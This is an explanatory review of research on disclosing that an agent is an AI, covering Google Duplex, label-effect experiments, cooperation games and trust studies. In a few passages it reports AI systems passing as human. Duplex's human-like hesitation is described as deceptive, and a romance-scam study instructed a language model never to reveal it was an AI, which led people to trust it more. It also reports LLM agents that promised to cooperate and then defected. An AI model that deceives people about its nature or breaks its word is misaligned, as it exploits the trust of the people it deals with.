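# Does telling people that an agent is an AI change how they treat it, and what follows?

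## What disclosure is and how its effect is measured

AI disclosure means telling people that they are dealing with an artificial intelligence (AI) and not a human. People may treat a machine differently once they know what it is, even if it behaves exactly like a person, and psychologists have studied that possibility since at least the 1990s. It reached a much wider public on 8 May 2018, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of two phone calls at the company's developer conference. In one, a computer program called Google Duplex booked an appointment at a hair salon, and in the other it tried to reserve a restaurant table. The people who answered seemed not to notice that they were talking to a machine.

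Leviathan and Matias (2018) explained in *Google Duplex* how the company managed this. Duplex handled only narrow tasks, such as making an appointment or asking about holiday opening hours, and Google trained it on anonymised phone conversations. The engineers added "hmm"s and "uh"s, partly to cover gaps while the software was processing. They also tuned the delay before each reply. Duplex responded in under a tenth of a second in some simple exchanges, and sometimes waited longer than necessary after a complicated sentence because a pause there sounded more natural. The NZ Herald reported that in one call the person on the other end asked the program "What's up, man?" and called it "sir".

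The developers in the hall cheered, but the reaction elsewhere was mixed. Meyer (2018), in *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*, quoted the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who called the demonstration "horrifying" and saw the hesitation noises as a way to deceive whoever picked up. Two days after the demonstration, Google promised to build disclosure into the product. By August its test calls opened by saying, in effect, that the Google Assistant was calling to make a reservation for a client, according to Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along*. In July 2025 TechSpot's *Hate calling businesses?* reported that every automated call from Google still began with a similar announcement. In November 2026 Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini* described how Duplex developed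 into the calls that Google's assistant Gemini now makes for its users. Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*, reported that Gemini identifies itself as AI on these calls and that businesses can refuse them.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

The argument over Duplex tended not to distinguish what the caller is, what anyone tells the person on the other end about it, what that person believes, and how the caller behaves. Between May and August 2018, the statement at the start of the call changed, but the caller was still software. Google deliberately kept Duplex's manner of speaking, including the hesitations. Scott Huffman, a Google vice-president, said that a plainly digital voice had led to a lot of hang-ups and unfinished bookings.

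The critics wanted different changes. Miles Brundage, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked for some sort of notification. The writer Stewart Brand, quoted by TechCentral, thought robotic voices should always sound synthetic, which is a rule about behaviour rather than a statement. Google's August calls included a notification, but the voice did not sound synthetic.

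Whether people believe they are dealing with an AI is hard to measure, because nobody can observe belief directly. For decades, people could mostly tell from the sound of a voice. Croucher (2026), in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, argues that this is ending, and points to Dessa, a speech model from Jack Dorsey's company Block that laughs mid-sentence and interrupts as people do. Someone who hears a voice like that without being told what it is has to guess. Disclosure doesn't guarantee belief, because people may miss the statement, forget it, or suspect a trick.

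An AI label is any statement or sign telling a person that the other party is an AI, whether or not that is true. The label effect is the change in a person's behaviour that the AI label alone causes, with the other party's behaviour held constant. Huffman's hang-ups are therefore not evidence of a label effect, because Google changed the voice.

Silence is also different from a false claim to be human. On the recordings, Duplex sounded like a person but never claimed to be one, which Tufekci still considered deceptive. A bot that answers "no" when someone asks whether it is a machine is lying. The NZ Herald reported that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson wanted bots, at a bare minimum, to answer that question truthfully, which would still let them say nothing until asked. The "Blade Runner" laws that the Columbia professor Tim Wu proposed in 2017 would have stopped companies from deploying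 machines that imitate humans and hide what they are. Some responses fall between silence and a lie. TechCentral reported that Google's Assistant avoided questions about its birthplace or gave answers such as "I was born in a meeting".

The effect of an AI label is measured against a comparison condition, in which people are either told nothing or told that the agent is human. If half the people on an unlabelled call already suspect a machine, only the other half learn something new from the label, so its effect will probably look smaller than it would against a firm assurance that the caller is human. Researchers call an experimental condition transparent when participants learn which parties are AI and opaque when they do not. "Opaque" can cover both silence and a lie, so it helps to check which one an experiment used.

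Duplex also called on behalf of a customer, so a receptionist who hung up was turning away someone who wanted a haircut. An AI delegate is an AI that decides or speaks for a particular person, who gains or loses by the result. The person or organisation on whose behalf an AI agent acts is its principal. An autonomous agent in a laboratory game may have no principal, in which case cheating it takes money from no one in particular. People can't learn from the label "AI" alone whether an agent has a principal or what it is trying to do. In *#38*, an issue of a newsletter on voice AI, Mehta (2026) describes having an assistant phone a friend, with too little disclosure for the friend to know why an agent was calling. Intent disclosure would provide that information by telling people what the AI's instructions are as well as that it is an AI.

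Labeling texts and pictures as AI-made also differs from disclosing that an agent is an AI, although lawmakers often treat the two together. NPO Radio 1's *AI-telefonist moet zich voortaan direct prijsgeven*, a Dutch report from August 2026, lists chatbots, AI receptionists and AI-made images under the same new European transparency rule. But a picture does not respond to the person looking at it, so someone who learns that a machine painted it may like it less but cannot cooperate with it, cheat it or make it an offer. Studies of content labels are therefore weak evidence about how people treat agents.

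### The two-by-two design

A two-by-two design isolates the effect of the label by separately varying what the partner is and what people are told it is, which gives four groups. Comparing only people who know they are playing with a human and people who know they are playing with a bot would not isolate this effect, because the two partners differ in how they act as well as in what they are called.

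A much-cited 2019 study by Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, recruited 698 people in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The tradeoff in the title is the claim that an agent achieves less when it reveals that it is an AI than when it passes as human. Each participant played at least 50 rounds of a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate or exploit each other. Of the 350 who played with a human, 170 were told the truth and 180 were told that their partner was a bot. Of the 348 who played with a bot, 188 were told the truth and 160 were told that it was human. According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026), crossing the partner's real identity with the stated one let the researchers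 separate the machine's performance from the effects of being perceived as artificial.

After the game, the team asked participants to recall what they had heard about their partner. Ten could not, and the team dropped them along with their partners. This memory check measures belief only indirectly, because a participant can remember the words "your partner is human" and still think they are false.

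Suppose an experiment of this kind produced the following cooperation rates, which are invented.

| | Label says "human" | Label says "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Partner is a human | 50% | 38% |
| Partner is an AI | 60% | 44% |

Each row shows how cooperation changes with the label when the kind of partner stays the same. The AI label lowers cooperation by 12 points for human partners (50 to 38) and by 16 points for AI partners (60 to 44), so the label effect averages minus 14 points. The columns compare the behaviour of the two kinds of partner under the same label. The imaginary AI gets 10 points more cooperation than the human when both are labelled "human" and 6 points more when both are labelled "AI", so the behaviour effect averages plus 8 points.

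Cooperation is 50% with the known human and 44% with the known bot. This 6-point gap is the 14 points lost to the label minus the 8 gained by the AI's good behaviour. A study that compared only those two groups would report a mild reluctance to cooperate with machines and miss more than half of the label effect. If the AI were a little more skilful, so that cooperation with the known bot also reached 50%, the gap would disappear even though the label would still lower cooperation by 14 points.

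The 12 and the 16 also differ, which statisticians call an interaction. Here the label hurts the AI more than the human, and the average hides this difference. Someone deciding whether a real AI should identify itself needs only the AI row, which takes just two groups, one given the AI with the label and one given the same AI without it.

### Four games

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from four games, usually with real money at stake.

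In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Suppose mutual cooperation pays $3 each, mutual defection pays $1 each, and a lone defector gets $5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does ($5 instead of $3, or $1 instead of nothing), but if both defect, each gets $1 instead of the $3 they could have had. People defect out of greed for the $5 or fear of getting nothing. If they cooperate less with a partner labelled as a machine, either motive could be the reason, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

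The trust game helps here because the players move in turn. A sender starts with $10 and passes any part of it to a receiver. The experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver returns any part of the total. If the sender passes the full $10, the receiver holds $30 and can send back $15, so that both finish with $15, or keep it all. The amount passed measures trust only roughly, because generous people and people who like taking risks also pass more. The receiver moves last and has nothing to fear from the sender, so a receiver who returns less to a machine than to a person isn't doing it for self-protection.

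Experimenters use the ultimatum game to study fairness. A proposer suggests how to split $10, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the proposer offers $2 and the responder accepts, the proposer gets $8 and the responder gets $2. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would take any positive offer, so a refusal shows that someone will pay to punish a split they dislike. Experimenters can put a machine in either role, to measure how much people offer a machine or which splits they will accept from one.

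A public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Four players each get $10 and can put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all four. Each dollar a player contributes therefore returns only 50 cents to that player. If everyone contributes everything, each player leaves with $20. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the pot of $30 becomes $60, and that player leaves with $25 while the others leave with $15 each. Programs can replace some of the players, with or without the humans knowing which players are programs.

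All of these games can be one-shot, meaning that the players meet only once, or repeated with the same partner. In a one-shot game, a label can affect behavior only through what people already think of machines. In a repeated game, defection now may bring punishment later, and players can learn what their partner is like. Testing whether a label's effect fades with experience therefore requires repeated play.

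Repeated play also makes the definition less clear. After the first round, holding the partner's behaviour constant can only mean that the partner follows the same strategy, because its actual moves depend on what the person has done. For example, the bot in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment ran a learning algorithm called S++, which keeps a running figure for the payoff it expects. The figure starts at the value of mutual cooperation and falls as the people it plays with defect. The lower it gets, the less likely the algorithm is to try for mutual cooperation. Labelled bots met more defection, so their figure fell further. Some of the gap late in the game may therefore be the bot's reaction to the extra defection the label caused early on. For rounds 2 and 3, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues controlled statistically for how often the partner had cooperated so far.

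### Field experiments, deception and null results

A randomised field experiment is closer to a real phone call about a haircut than fifty rounds of an online game between strangers. A company randomly assigns real customers, who usually don't know they are in a study, to a labelled or an unlabelled agent, and records behaviour such as hanging up, buying or repaying a loan. Because the assignment is random, the two groups are alike on average in everything except the label.

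Ordinary business records can't replace it. In the 2018 Duplex trials, the businesses were hand-picked and knew they were part of a test. Google's current calls include the announcement as standard, so there is no unlabelled group for comparison, and businesses that dislike such calls can opt out, so the ones that still answer are more tolerant. Field experiments are also incomplete, because a firm typically varies only the label on its own bot, which fills only the AI row of the table. They usually compare the label with saying nothing about what the agent is, and often don't measure what customers believed.

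The full two-by-two design has a different drawback, since two of its four groups are told something false. In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment, those groups included 340 of the 698 participants. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions* describes the false information as the crucial aspect of the study, and it is hard to see how the team could have filled those two groups without it. Psychologists generally allow deception when the question requires it and the researchers explain themselves afterwards. Experimental economists mostly forbid it, arguing that participants who expect lies stop believing instructions, which would make a label useless as a treatment.

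Researchers can partly avoid deceiving participants. They can say that a partner may be a human or a program, without saying which, but then they don't know what participants assume. In a one-shot game, they can also have a program replay choices that earlier human players made, which lets them truthfully call the partner a program while keeping the behaviour human.

When a study finds no statistically significant difference between a labelled and an unlabelled agent, its data cannot exclude a label effect of zero, but they may not exclude a large effect either. Such a result is often misread as showing that the label does nothing. In the first round of the same experiment, the regression coefficient for a supposedly human partner was a non-significant 0.13, with a standard error of 0.15. If the coefficient is on the usual log-odds scale and about half the players cooperate, the 90 per cent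 confidence interval runs from roughly 3 percentage points more cooperation with supposed bots to roughly 9 points more with supposed humans. The first-round data are therefore compatible with no label effect and with one nearly as large as the roughly ten points that the team reported for the whole game.

To show that a label makes no meaningful difference, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide in advance the smallest difference that would matter, say 5 points in either direction, and then test whether the data rule out anything bigger. The common method uses two one-sided tests, one against each limit. At the 5 per cent level, this means checking that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between the limits. An interval from minus 3 to plus 9 fails. With the same estimate, the experiment would have needed more than 8,000 participants to pass, about twelve times as many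 as it had.

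## Cooperation: when people work less willingly with a known machine

People often cooperate less with a partner they take for a machine than with one they take for a human, even if the two act alike. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, call this the machine penalty. It depends on what people believe about their partner, so it also applies to a human mistaken for a machine, but not to a machine that passes as human. The penalty differs from the better-known reluctance to follow a computer's forecasts because the machine is the other party to a deal rather than a tool.

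### A ten-point penalty that did not wear off

Much of the later work builds on a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, in which participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma after being told, truthfully or falsely, that their partner was a human or a bot. Across both labels, participants cooperated slightly more with bots (46%) than with humans (41%). The bots' algorithm rewarded cooperation, forgave some lapses and punished long spells of defection. This kept cooperation roughly steady, while cooperation between humans declined. But partners labelled as bots received about ten percentage points less cooperation than partners labelled as humans. Bots therefore did better than real humans when labelled as human, but worse when labelled as bots. The bots labelled as bots eventually caught up with the known humans, but only because cooperation between humans had fallen so far.

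In the first round, there was no clear gap between cooperation with a supposedly human partner and cooperation with a known bot. In rounds 2 and 3, the regression coefficients for a supposedly human partner were 0.47 and 0.40, or roughly 10 to 12 percentage points more cooperation if they are on the log-odds scale. Chance could easily account for the 0.34 rise in the coefficient between the first round and the second, since the standard error of that rise is about 0.22 if the two estimates are independent. The data therefore don't establish that people start with an open mind and turn against the bot once play begins.

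The researchers also found no sign that the gap closed over the 50 rounds. People had plenty of time to discover that the bot would cooperate if they did, but this experience made no detectable difference to how they responded to the label.

The team then told another 190 people that their partner was a bot and, before the game, had them read that data suggested they would be better off treating it like a human. They cooperated about as little as people who had played a labelled bot without the advice. The advice was probably sound, since people who cooperated more with bots also earned more (a correlation of 0.58), although some of them may simply have had smoother games. The failure of one vague sentence about "data" shows that a fix this simple doesn't work, but it is little evidence about whether a worked example or a few practice rounds would help.

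### Do people expect less from machines?

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to defect, because they don't care what it earns, or because they don't feel guilty about cheating it. These motives are hard to separate in a repeated game, since a player may defect to retaliate for an earlier round. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) therefore used one-shot games. Participants in the United States played either another person or an AI and also predicted what their partner would do. The researchers set the AI's chance of cooperating to the rate they had already recorded among humans in the same role. The two kinds of partner therefore behaved the same on average, and the researchers didn't have to deceive participants about which kind they were playing.

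In their simplified trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chose between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player got nothing. Each point was worth two cents. Among second players, who knew that the first player had already cooperated, 75% shared with a human and 34% with an AI. Yet beforehand, 79% had expected a human partner to cooperate and 83% had expected the AI to.

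In the team's prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperated earned 30 fewer points than by defecting, whatever the partner did, and the partner earned 70 more. That trade is worthwhile to someone who values a partner's point at more than three-sevenths of their own, but not to someone who places no value on a machine's points. What a player expects the partner to do doesn't change the trade, though it matters to people who want to cooperate only with cooperators. In this game, 49% cooperated with humans and 36% with the AI. The game of Chicken is similar, except that mutual defection leaves both players with nothing, so a player who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating. In that game, 69% cooperated with humans and 56% with the AI.

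Karpus and colleagues named this pattern algorithm exploitation. People who expect their partner to cooperate are more likely to take advantage of a machine than of a human. In the prisoner's dilemma, 71% of people who expected a human partner to cooperate did so themselves, compared with 54% of those who expected an AI partner to cooperate. In a review, Yasseri and colleagues describe the same pattern as an unequal obligation, in which people expect an artificial partner to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return.

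The team used a fourth game, Stag Hunt, to test whether people simply like beating machines. In this game, a player who defects against a cooperator earns 50 points instead of 100, but the cooperator gets nothing. A player who badly wanted to finish ahead of the machine would accept the lower score. Cooperation was 86% with humans and 80% with the AI, which is not a significant difference. So cooperation with the AI fell clearly only in games where defecting could earn a player more money.

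The evidence for a gap is very strong for second players in the trust game but weaker for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. One-sided tests gave p-values of 0.028 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.025 in Chicken, and ordinary two-sided tests would put both close to 0.05. Expectations of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma were also a little lower for the AI (52%, against 59% for humans). That difference wasn't statistically significant, but this doesn't show that expectations were equal. Low expectations can't explain why second players in the trust game kept the money, but they may contribute a little to the gaps in games where both sides move at once.

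### Who loses when someone cheats a machine?

The AI in these games did not play on anyone's behalf, so it is not obvious why a decent person should hold back from exploiting it. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) tested whether this matters in an online experiment that varied what 1,198 people were told about the machine's earnings. When participants knew that a human would receive the money, they showed much more concern for the machine's payoff, and reciprocated more when its choices benefited them, than when they knew that nobody would. Those told nothing about the money showed only weak concern.

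All of these conditions used the label "machine", so at least part of the penalty comes from what people infer about who is behind the machine. The same team reviewed the instructions of more than 160 earlier studies and found that they handled machine payoffs in drastically different ways. The size of the penalty is therefore hard to compare across studies, because participants can play the same game with the same label and still have different ideas about who loses from a defection.

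### Guilt, and the comparison with Japan

The best evidence on guilt comes from a comparison between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, then compared the results with those of the 604 American participants in the 2021 paper. The table gives the share of people who cooperated.

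| Game and role | US, with human | US, with AI | Japan, with human | Japan, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

In both countries, first players cooperated with the AI at least as often as with humans. They had no way to exploit it, and leaving the decision to it made sense if they trusted it. Among second players, the gap between cooperation with humans and with the AI was 41 points in the United States and 10 in Japan. The statistical evidence for this difference between countries is strong for the trust game but not for the prisoner's dilemma alone.

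Karpus and colleagues describe algorithm exploitation as absent in Japan, but their data don't support a claim that strong, though it is fair to call it weaker there. A ten-point gap is as large as the penalty in the 2019 experiment, and the team calculated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed in the two games pooled. The team also collected the Japanese data in the summer of 2021, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot, and the American data come from the older dataset, not a new replication.

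After seeing the outcome, participants rated their feelings from 0 to 6. Americans who had exploited a cooperative human rated their guilt at 1.5 on average, and those who had exploited a cooperative AI rated it at 0.7. Japanese participants who had exploited the AI averaged 2.5, and their feelings did not differ significantly between human and AI victims. This fits the idea that guilt normally restrains people and that many Americans don't feel it towards machines. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* also reviews an older brain-imaging study that supports this idea. When people played rock-paper-scissors against a human, a brain region used to work out what others are thinking became active, but it did not when they played a machine that followed a known rule.

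However, the guilt scores have a selection problem because they come only from people who defected. Anyone who would have felt terrible about cheating probably cooperated, and so was left out of the comparison. The researchers also asked about guilt after the choice, when people may adjust their feelings to fit what they did. And when they accounted for age, gender and other traits, the difference in guilt between the countries was no longer significant at the 5% level (p rose from 0.031 to 0.072). To show that guilt causes the difference in cooperation, researchers would have to change how guilty people feel about cheating a machine and then see whether they treat it better.

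The explanations based on guilt and on indifference to the machine's payoff may partly overlap, because it is hard to feel guilty if nobody was harmed. But the Japanese participants reported guilt towards an AI whose points benefited no one. Karpus and colleagues suggest that they may have imagined a person who stood to gain, or worried about their reputation. Of the three explanations, indifference to the payoff has the best support, because von Schenk and colleagues varied the payoff information directly and behaviour changed with it.

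### The average across studies

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 146 studies in which agents and humans performed the same role equally well. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

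The average depends heavily on what counts as cooperation. For prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money with a recipient who has no say, people gave much less to agents than to humans (g = −0.65, nine studies). For strategic economic behaviour, in games where each player's result depends on the other's choice, the effect was −0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.01). The prisoner's dilemma fits this second category best. If about half the players cooperate, −0.09 is a shortfall of about 4 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 9 points to none. The ten-point shortfall in the 2019 experiment is therefore on the high side.

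This split would make sense if people care little about a machine's payoff but still care about their own. Selfish people may have a reason to cooperate with a machine in a strategic game, where it might cooperate back, but they have no such reason to give it money. A separate measure that included moral acts and feelings of guilt was also lower for agents (−0.38).

Zhou and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024 and found no study of generative AI that met their criteria, so the averages describe older and mostly simpler agents. Most of the experiments were single encounters between two parties, with mainly Western participants. The review included studies in which the agent and the human differed in voice or appearance, so some of the effects may come from a robotic voice or face and not from the label. The team also sorted the results into categories after reading the studies,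 and a different sorting could change the averages.

### Agents that can talk

The bots in the 2019 experiment could only choose between two buttons. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, used agents built on GPT-4, a large language model (LLM) of the kind used in chatbots. They recruited 1,152 people, mostly university students, in three Chinese cities to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Before choosing, each player sent their partner two messages.

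The agents came in three versions that differed only in the character their instructions described. "Cooperative" agents were supposed to help their partner, "selfish" agents to maximise their own score, and "fair" agents to balance their own interest against the common one, with a slight lean towards their own. Half of the students knew whether they were playing with "humans" or "intelligent machines", while the other half were told only that it could be either.

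Among students who knew they were dealing with an AI, cooperation with the fair agents was about as high as cooperation between humans. It was about half a standard deviation lower with the cooperative agents and almost a full standard deviation lower with the selfish ones. For the fair agents, the estimated difference was 0.11 standard deviations, but with 144 people in each group, the data can't rule out a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

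Surprisingly, people treated the fair agents better than the cooperative ones. The cooperative agents consistently kept their promises, while the fair agents sometimes agreed to cooperate and then defected, mainly to avoid a risky or unequal outcome, much as the human players did. Students also guessed how often other people in their condition had cooperated, with a cash bonus for a correct answer. Their guesses were highest for the fair agents and split for the cooperative ones, where some expected others to return the kindness and some expected others to exploit it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the fair agents established cooperation as a norm. That may be right, but the team never varied promise-breaking on its own, so something else about the fair agents' messages or choices could explain the result.

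Some of the penalty remained even with the fair agents. Students reached agreements to cooperate with them more often than with other humans, but also broke those agreements more often. These two differences seem to have roughly cancelled out, leaving overall cooperation similar.

The main comparison, between a known AI and a known human, can show that a well-designed agent makes up for its label, but not that the label does no harm. Wang and colleagues report the same main results for students who were told only "machines or humans". So the cooperative and selfish agents did worse than humans even when students hadn't been told for certain that these agents were machines, which suggests that much of the shortfall came from how the agents acted.

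Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, found even less sign of a penalty. Their 234 participants, at two British universities, played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Three groups knew that they were playing against GPT-5.2, a more recent model. One couldn't chat with it, one chatted before the first round of each game, and one chatted before every round. A fourth group played other people and chatted before every round.

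Participants cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds without chat, in 84% after a single chat at the start, and in 85% with chat before every round. With the same chances to chat, they cooperated about 8 percentage points less with humans than with the AI, but this difference was only marginally significant and was not distinguishable from zero in the last three games. In contrast, cooperation fell when people knew they were facing an AI in several experiments that Anwar and Georgalos cite, including one by Dvorak and colleagues in 2025.

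In this game, defecting against a partner who retaliates earns less than cooperating. Mutual cooperation earned a player 30 points a round over an expected five rounds, or 150 in total. A player who defected at once, against a partner who then never cooperated again, would get 37 points in the first round and 17 in each of an expected four more, or 105 in total. A player therefore has a selfish reason to cooperate if the partner will too, and the two can settle that by talking. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of about 90% of games or more in every group, and it rarely defected first.

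People seemed to play differently with human and AI partners. The researchers estimated that 40% played tit-for-tat with a human, copying the partner's last move, while nobody did with the AI. They also estimated that 40% always cooperated with the AI, compared with 15% with a human. But most games had hardly any defection, so people who seemed to cooperate unconditionally may never have had a defection to retaliate against.

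The comparison between human and AI partners also mixes the effect of the label with other differences. The AI cooperated more reliably than the humans did, and chats with it could last 120 seconds, compared with 40 seconds between humans. The groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster, while the human pairs played in Birmingham. Any of these differences could explain the 8-point gap. The group that played the AI without chat was also in Birmingham, but a change of city is unlikely to explain a jump of 35 points. No group played humans without chat, so we don't know whether there was an AI penalty that conversation could remove.

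### Groups with machines in them

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) isolated the effect of the label in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*. Each group had three people and one bot, who played ten rounds of a public goods game with 100 tokens each per round. The bot always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. The researchers labelled it "human" for some groups and "AI" for others. After each round, players saw the group's total but not who had given what.

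The 236 participants contributed almost the same amounts under both labels. The estimated difference was 0.4 tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 fewer in the AI groups to 2.95 more. The result passes an equivalence test with limits of 5 tokens either way. The label also had no detectable effect on how participants played a later prisoner's dilemma with someone from their group.

Two details weaken the test a little. The team did not preregister the 5-token limits. It also seems to have treated the participants as independent, although they played in threes and reacted to the same totals, so the interval should probably be somewhat wider.

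Mutzner and colleagues think the pooled feedback explains the result, because nobody could see what the AI was doing. People's contributions did not clearly differ even between a bot that gave everything and one that gave nothing. Another explanation is that players couldn't lower the AI's payoff without also lowering other people's. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and split it four ways, so each token a player kept back reduced the bot's payoff by 0.375 tokens and the combined payoff of the two other humans by 0.75.

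An experiment by Makovi and colleagues helps to choose between these explanations. Nearly 2,000 people played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Every player was human, but the researchers told some groups' players that their three partners were machines. In the basic version, players saw only the total, as in Mutzner and colleagues' study. Even so, people who believed that all their partners were machines gave 2.4 to 4.0 tokens less per round than people in supposedly all-human groups. When players believed that only one or two of their partners were machines, they gave no less than people in supposedly all-human groups. That comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that the presence of other humans protects cooperation more than showing players only the total does.

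Makovi and colleagues also let players in some groups pay to reward or punish individual members. Reward or punishment alone raised contributions, but the machine penalty remained. When players could use both, the gap was no longer detectable (95% confidence interval from 1.5 tokens in the machines' favour to 2.3 against them). That range overlaps with the one for punishment alone (1.0 to 4.2 tokens), so a smaller penalty may well have remained.

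The players' reactions to rewards suggest why narrowing the gap took both rewards and punishment. When only rewards were available, people who had just received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to cut their next contribution, as if testing how little they could give. They didn't do this with supposed humans. The possibility of punishment stopped this, even though players punished in only 2 to 4% of the cases where they could. The researchers noticed this pattern after the fact and present it as exploratory. The gap may also have narrowed partly because people gave less to supposed humans. Compared with either tool alone, the combination raised contributions to supposed machines by 1.8 tokens and lowered contributions to supposed humans by about 1, although the drop was not statistically significant.

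### What separates the settings

The drop in cooperation is clearest when a person can gain by exploiting a machine and no human visibly loses. This was the situation for the second player in the American trust game, for people with partners labelled as machines in the 2019 experiment, and for people in groups where every partner was supposedly a machine. The drop shrinks when the same selfish choice would also hurt other people, as in the mixed groups. Japan is a partial exception, since people there mostly shared with an AI that had no human behind it.

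The threat of retaliation doesn't seem to be enough to make people cooperate with a known machine as much as with a human. The 2019 bots punished long defection, but the drop in cooperation still lasted for 50 rounds. Punishment alone didn't remove it in Makovi and colleagues' groups either. Conversation may help more, because cooperation reached human levels in both experiments with talking agents. But those agents also behaved well, which may have made up for a drop caused by the label. A direct test would pair people with the same language model, with or without chat, and tell some of them that it's an AI and others that it's a human.

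Most commercial agents act on someone's behalf, but the largest penalties in the laboratory were for machines that played for nobody. The 41-point gap in the American trust game therefore probably overstates the penalty for an AI that people know is acting for someone. If people are told only that it is an AI, they may treat it as though it acts for nobody, as von Schenk and colleagues' participants tended to when they were told nothing about the money.

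## Trust: whether the label helps people judge a partner

In trust games run by Karpus and colleagues, first players relied on an AI about as often as on a human, though American second players often took advantage of the AI. Relying on a partner is different from treating it well, and is wise only if the partner deserves it. An AI label that makes people warier could therefore still help them, if it makes them warier of partners that don't deserve their trust.

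### Attitude, choice and calibration

Surveys measure trust as an attitude, by asking people how honest or dependable a partner seems, while economic games measure it as a choice to take a risk. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) describes trust in the trust game as voluntarily taking a risk based on what a player believes the other will do. Someone can rate a partner highly in a survey and still refuse to hand over any money in a game.

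People's choices also depend on more than their beliefs about how others will behave. In *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo had people play a trust game with either a human or a machine that made each choice as often as humans did. Participants' beliefs about how others would behave were the same in both cases, but they trusted the machine more. The researchers attribute part of the difference to betrayal aversion, the extra reluctance to risk money when the loss would come from a person's decision to cheat.

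Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the other party is, so less trust can be an improvement. Suppose someone can keep $10 or pass it to a partner who usually gives back $6. If a label lowers their trust and they keep the money, they will usually be $4 better off.

More trust can also be harmful. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied romance scams, in which a fraudster builds a relationship online before asking for money. Participants chatted for seven days with both a human operator and a language model instructed never to reveal it was an AI. They trusted the language model more, although many could tell afterwards which partner it had been. In a real scam, that extra trust would leave the victim more exposed. No group in the experiment saw a label, so it can't show whether a warning would have helped.

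In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) finds that people sometimes underuse AI that would benefit them and sometimes rely too much on AI that works badly. To tell which of these mistakes a label corrects, researchers need to know both how much people trust the partner and how it behaves.

### Choosing a partner who might be a bot

Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues measured both in three experiments with 975 people in the UK and the United States (*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, 2025). Each participant played as either a selector, who had money to invest, or a candidate, who wanted to receive it.

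A selector starts each round with 10 points and meets two candidates. The selector can ask both one question, such as how many points they would give back, and all three players see the replies. The selector then keeps the points or invests them in one candidate. The investment triples, so the chosen candidate receives 30 points and the other gets nothing. Meanwhile, each candidate decides how many of the 30 points to return if chosen. The selector gains by investing only if the chosen candidate returns more than 10 points.

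Selectors also predict how much each candidate will return. The gap between the predicted and actual return shows how well calibrated their trust is.

Participants played in groups of five selectors and ten candidates. In the mixed groups, five candidates were bots running on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The researchers gave the bots the rules and an invented personality but no strategy, and the bots did not learn between rounds. Everyone was anonymous and the trios changed every round, so selectors could learn what candidates were generally like but could not build a relationship with any one of them.

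The bots were much better partners than the humans. In the first experiment, they returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for human candidates in the same groups. Their returns varied less, and they kept their promises, while humans often returned less than they had promised. The bots were also easy to recognise in principle, because their replies averaged 120 characters, while human replies averaged 48.

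Nobody in the first experiment knew that there were bots, and selectors didn't come to favour them. They chose humans in 45% of rounds and bots in 41%. They expected 12.8 points from human candidates, 1.4 too many, and 13.7 from bots, 5.4 too few. In effect, they attributed some of each group's behaviour to the other, so they underestimated how much more generous the bots were.

This misattribution grew during the game. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues), an earlier paper on the first two experiments, reports that selectors in the first round expected 11.8 points from humans, who returned 12.9 on average. In the last round, selectors expected 13.7, but humans returned 9.7, less than selectors had invested.

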